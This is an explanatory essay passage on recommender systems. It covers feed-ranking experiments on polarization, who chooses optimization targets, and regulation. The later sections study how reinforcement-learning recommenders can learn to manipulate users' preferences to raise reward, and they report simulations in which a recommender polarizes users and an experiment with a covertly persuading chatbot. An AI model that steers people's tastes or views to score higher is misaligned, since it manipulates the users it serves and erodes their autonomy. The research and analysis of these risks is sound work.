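Users' influence on each other also complicates A/B tests. Suppose a new ranking directly makes each person who gets it 2 points less hostile. If the whole platform adopted it, friends' calmer posts would make everyone another 2 points less hostile. In a test on half the users, the calmer posts reach both groups and reduce hostility by 1 point in each. The test group improves by 3 points and the control group by 1, so the measured effect is 2 points, but a full launch would bring 4. A platform can reduce this problem by assigning whole communities to one version, though it then has fewer independent groups to compare.

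Creators' reactions are even harder to measure, because few politicians would rewrite their posts for a small experiment. If the whole platform changed its ranking, they might write more constructively or learn to imitate whatever the new ranking promotes.

Field experiments have had mixed results. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes a study on Meta's platforms in which showing people fewer like-minded sources did not reduce polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports similar null results for chronological feeds and for limits on reshared posts. It also cites a 2026 *Nature* study in which Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between chronological and algorithmic feeds and found no change in affective polarization. But Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) used a browser extension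 to move polarizing posts down people's X feeds for ten days, and this narrowed the gap in feelings toward the two parties by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

Stray and colleagues then ran a larger and longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of US desktop users. The analysis covers 9,386 people, randomly assigned to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. One ranking promoted posts that software rated as compassionate or well-reasoned and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

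Across all five rankings, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in feelings toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. Affective polarization in the US has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so the narrowing reverses roughly two and a half years of that increase. People felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. The rankings had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The ranking that added news did not improve news knowledge either.

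Polarization was one of ten main outcomes and its change was barely statistically significant, so this result alone is modest evidence. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes it more credible. The altered feeds were still running during the final survey, so the effect seems to last for months under continued treatment, but we don't know whether it would last after people returned to the normal feed. The extension also couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform might produce a larger effect.

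This effect is too small to serve as a reward for personalizing one user's feed. If polarization scores follow a bell curve, a random person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a random person with a normal one about 51 percent of the time. One user's survey answers are therefore almost useless for judging whether the feed is reducing that user's polarization. A more practical approach, following the experiment, is to rank posts by qualities that software can recognize and then check the effect on polarization across thousands of people.

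Social and individual targets also conflicted in these results. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was larger, at 0.068, for the ranking that added news, which also had the largest estimated effect on polarization. A recommender trained on satisfaction might well have removed the news.

### Who chooses the target

For now, the companies that run recommenders mostly choose what those systems optimize for. The Berkman Klein Center's *Better Feeds* (2025) points out that more clicks and views this quarter suit a business that sells advertising. Subscription businesses have more reason to care about retention, but they too can profit from habit. Edelson's *A new framework for understanding algorithmic feeds and how to fix them* notes that the safest design is not always the most profitable.

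Reducing polarization does not always reduce engagement, though. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but raised it by 0.32 on X. So X might be able to reduce polarization without losing any user time, while Facebook would probably lose a little. Another option is to let people choose a feed the platform did not design. Members of the team are building open-source recommenders for Bluesky users, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

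The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms and lawmakers to make sure that companies disclose how their recommenders work, give users real choices, set protective defaults and publish audited assessments of long-term effects. The defaults matter most for the many people who never open the settings. The audits would make it harder for a company to say it optimizes for one outcome while it optimizes for another.

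The law has started to penalize addictive design. In March 2026, the decision in K.G.M. v. Meta held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive social media platforms (Brookings, 2026). State and federal legislation has also targeted features that lawmakers consider addictive. Liability makes harmful designs more expensive, but each company still decides what its recommender should maximize instead.

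In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and requires the largest platforms to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Neither rule sets a target outcome for recommenders. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent feed resets and feedback controls with lasting effects. Trattner writes that the guidelines are voluntary but inform the Commission's judgments about whether platforms meet their binding duties to protect minors. A proposed Digital Fairness Act, which could add rules on unfair personalization, was still in preparation in November 2026.

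## Would a recommender that plans ahead try to change what its users want?

A recommender can raise almost any of the scores discussed so far in two ways. It can get better at finding what people already want, or it can change what they want into something easier to supply. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that reinforcement learning could lead a recommender to do the latter, and several groups have since worked out the argument in detail. It has four steps:

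1. What people see can change what they want.
2. Some wants are easier to satisfy or predict than others.
3. A system that plans ahead earns reward for future engagement as well as present engagement.
4. Such a system can therefore score higher by moving people toward the wants that are easier to satisfy.

Training strengthens whatever choices tend to come before high reward, so a recommender can learn to change what its users want even if nobody at the company intends it and the software has no concept of manipulation.

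Suppose someone watches documentaries for 10 minutes a day and would continue to indefinitely. If the service shows conspiracy videos instead, this person watches only 6 minutes a day for the first ten days, but then acquires a taste for them and watches 14. A myopic system keeps showing documentaries. Over 30 days, though, documentaries yield 300 minutes and conspiracy videos 340, so a system that maximizes viewing over the whole month shows conspiracy videos. Their total viewing time exceeds that of documentaries only after day 20, and if future viewing is discounted by a factor below about 0.93 a day, their discounted total never does.

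The sums are the same if we replace the conspiracy videos with guitar lessons that are dull for the first ten days. The problem is hard to fix mostly because the reward is based on minutes, so it is the same for both changes of taste.

### From an incentive to a behaviour

The second step is plausible, but nobody has measured it well. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons to believe it: a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. They also write that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

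Even if all four steps hold, they show only that the strategy would raise the system's score. The system still has to learn it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the system's score, and "revealed" if the training method could learn that behaviour with enough data and capacity. A system may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

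The YouTube system of Chen and colleagues counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, so it could not have learned from a taste that takes ten days to form. Longer horizons bring the noise problem of the chocolate-and-kale model, which would also make it hard to detect items that slowly make people easier to please. Spotify's podcast system comes closer, because its 60-day forecasts give a show credit for becoming a habit. This rewards changing what a listener wants, although most people would consider the change harmless.

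A standard planning algorithm can find a manipulative strategy when one is available. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. A user's interests therefore affect the system's future reward even if the system has no representation of them. What the system shows can also affect those interests.

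Kasirzadeh and Evans then simulated a political news recommender trained with Q-learning, an RL algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action. It consistently learned to polarize its simulated users early on, because recommendations that matched their new opinions then succeeded more often. They had programmed the simulated users' opinions to shift in response to recommendations. The result shows that a common algorithm can discover such an influence, but it doesn't measure how strong the influence is in real people.

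A recommender can also learn to change its users when its designers meant it not to plan ahead. Krueger and colleagues trained several recommenders side by side, each rewarded only for immediate results. At intervals, an outer program replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best, then slightly varied the copies' settings. A recommender that had made its users easier to predict performed well, so the program made more copies of it. Recommenders trained this way changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more than those trained without the outer program.

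The researchers had built drift into this simulation too, and they found that selection made it larger. But product teams do something similar when they try several versions of a myopic recommender and keep whichever has the best retention after three months. This process selects for long-term effects on users even though none of the versions plans for them. If one version retains people by narrowing their tastes, the team may choose it without knowing why it won.

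### Forecasting the shift before release

Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies estimate these changes before they release a new recommender, using existing records of the lists each person saw and the items they picked. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes that the better an item matches someone's current preferences, the more likely that person is to pick it. A neural network estimates those preferences from the person's history, and training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with this assumption, predict the real picks.

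The network can then simulate how people would respond to a recommender that nobody has used. The recommender produces a list, the network samples a choice from it, and that choice is added to the person's history, which may change the next estimate of their preferences. Repeating this for many users forecasts how a population's tastes would drift.

A forecast doesn't say which changes are bad. The researchers avoided defining bad changes and instead named two "safe shifts", meaning paths for a user's preferences that they were willing to trust. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the recommender chose items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The score for each pick x adds up how well it matches three sets of preferences:

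score = x·u(now) + x·u(start) + x·u(random)

Here u(now) is what the user wants at present, and x·u is large when the item matches u. The first term alone measures ordinary engagement. Suppose an angry political clip has a match of 0.9 with the user's present tastes, −0.1 with the original ones and 0 with those a random feed would have produced, for a total score of 0.8. A documentary with matches of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 1.7, so it ranks above the clip even though the user would now prefer the clip. Training on this score penalizes a recommender for moving people far from both safe paths.

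Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and all the users started near the same point. Users whose tastes were near either of two other points chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers then trained myopic and RL policies, with and without the penalty.

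| Policy | Match with present preferences (engagement) | Match with initial preferences | Match with preferences under random recommendations | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, RL got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic policy and drove users into one small region of the circle. Judged by these users' initial tastes, the items they picked had slightly negative value. The penalty kept users much closer to the safe paths, but it reduced RL's engagement by about 30 percent, to below that of the myopic policy. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

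The 16.05 shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that people would be better off, because the penalized policy was trained to maximize the combined score. The comparison between the two unpenalized policies doesn't have this flaw, since neither was trained on that score. However, the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they say that not every real setting will be like this.

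These scores also rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which no company could look up. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model instead, it still ranked both penalized RL policies above both unpenalized ones. But it scored the unpenalized RL policy at 8.91 when the true score was 6.33, and another unpenalized policy, trained entirely inside the learned model, at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. Its estimates for the penalized policies were much closer. The model therefore overestimated the policies that moved people furthest by the most, which is a problem for a safety check because it makes those policies look better than they are.

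### What the remedies cost

Keeping a recommender myopic is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't stop preferences from shifting. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the myopic policy pushed users' preferences toward the same region as the RL policy did, but less strongly. A myopic recommender also loses the benefits of planning, such as a well-ordered course of study.

A recommender that doesn't plan ahead can also damage users' tastes. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight describes an economic model published in 2026 in which people enjoy a style of music more as it becomes familiar, up to a point, and then grow tired of it. A recommender that judges music by a few weeks of engagement drops an unfamiliar style before listeners have had time to like it, and keeps playing a favourite until they are sick of it. Knight suggests that an algorithm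 controlling music discovery in 1978 would have tested early hip-hop on disco fans, measured low engagement and stopped promoting it.

In this model, a platform may also fail to account for its role in forming the tastes it measures. It can then predict very accurately how quickly people will tire of a style, even though its own repetition is tiring them. Moderate error in the recommendations improves listeners' welfare because mistakes lead the platform to play overplayed music less and new music more, but too much error makes listeners worse off. Salvador (2026) points out in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that the model is theoretical and uses no data from a platform. A service could also add variety on purpose instead of relying on mistakes.

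Knight recommends longer horizons so that platforms can cultivate new tastes, but this same ability worries Kasirzadeh and Evans. A system that can wait for someone to develop a new taste can do so whether the taste is for hip-hop or conspiracy videos.

Another remedy lets the system plan but removes the reward for changing preferences. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating their recommenders among separate groups of users, so that none would benefit later from changes it had made. This worked in two very simple test problems but not in their simulation of content recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues (2022) used causal inference to limit an RL system's ability to identify opportunities for manipulation. In the documentary example, we could do this by valuing every future video by the viewer's original tastes. Conspiracy videos would then count for 6 minutes a day throughout, and the planner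 would gain nothing by switching. But this requires knowing the viewer's original tastes and how much the viewer would have watched if those tastes had never changed, and neither appears in the data.

Removing a recommender's incentive to change users' preferences interferes with users less than penalizing change does. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to alter preferences can leave people free to be persuaded by a good argument, while a system with an incentive to preserve preferences might try to prevent that. But removing the incentive also protects users less, because harmful changes can still happen by accident.

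Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty will count some harmless changes as unsafe, since no list of safe shifts is complete. Someone who comes to love the guitar, for example, has moved away from their initial preferences, and probably from those a random feed would have produced. A random feed also isn't neutral, because on a platform where most videos are celebrity gossip, it would mostly show people celebrity gossip. The researchers' ideal baseline was how tastes would develop if people could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect data on that, so they used random recommendations instead.

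### Whose preferences count?

The scores in the table differ so much because each column rates the same picks by the preferences of a different version of the user. The present user is content with the RL policy, but the original user would get almost nothing from it. If we used only the present user's preferences, any change a system made to them could be justified once it had succeeded. Using only the original user's preferences would never count an acquired taste as a benefit. The combined score is a compromise that adds the two together, and somebody has to choose the weights.

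Carroll returned to this question with other colleagues in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which treats preferences as changing over time and open to influence by an AI system. They compared eight definitions of what such a system should maximize and found that each one either allowed influence that people may not want or was too risk-averse. They concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

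In the guitar example, the obvious difference is that the learner asked for lessons. A platform could use requests like this to decide which changes of taste to permit, and users could make these requests through the plain-language controls described earlier. This would help only with changes that people can name in advance, though, and few disco fans in 1978 would have asked for hip-hop.

### Evidence from real users

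The clearest evidence that a feed can change people comes from an experiment on X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 5,000 active US users spent about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as switching it off.

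Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Partisanship did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political views.

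This doesn't quite show that the effects are irreversible, because nobody in the experiment had the algorithmic feed turned on and then off. The two results come from different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed over X's default may respond differently to what they see. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality.

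They did find a likely reason why the effects last. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7 percent followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who did not. Their chronological feeds then contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who goes back to the chronological feed still follows these accounts, so part of the algorithm's influence remains whether or not their opinions have changed.

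Choosing to follow new accounts is fairly close to a preference shift in the sense used here, so the experiment supports the first step of the argument, but not the last. X's ranking weights from 2023 rewarded immediate responses such as replies and reposts, and nothing in the results suggests that the system was planning to change anyone. Engagement did rise when people switched the algorithm on, but the algorithm also picked more popular posts, averaging about 13,200 likes compared with 2,800. The researchers did not test whether people became more engaged because their views had changed. The experiment does suggest that a feed can shift opinions without being rewarded for it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent such shifts by keeping recommenders myopic.

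Deliberate covert persuasion had much less effect in another recent experiment. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second used a normal chatbot, and a third used the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

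The covert result is some reason to doubt that software can easily steer people without their noticing, but it is only indirect evidence about recommenders. The chatbot had to wait for one topic to come up, while a feed chooses the topic every time someone opens the app. A feed also works through other people's posts and can introduce users to accounts they keep following. And the researchers told the chatbot to always push against what the person already believed, while a recommender trained on engagement could push each person in whichever direction they resisted least.
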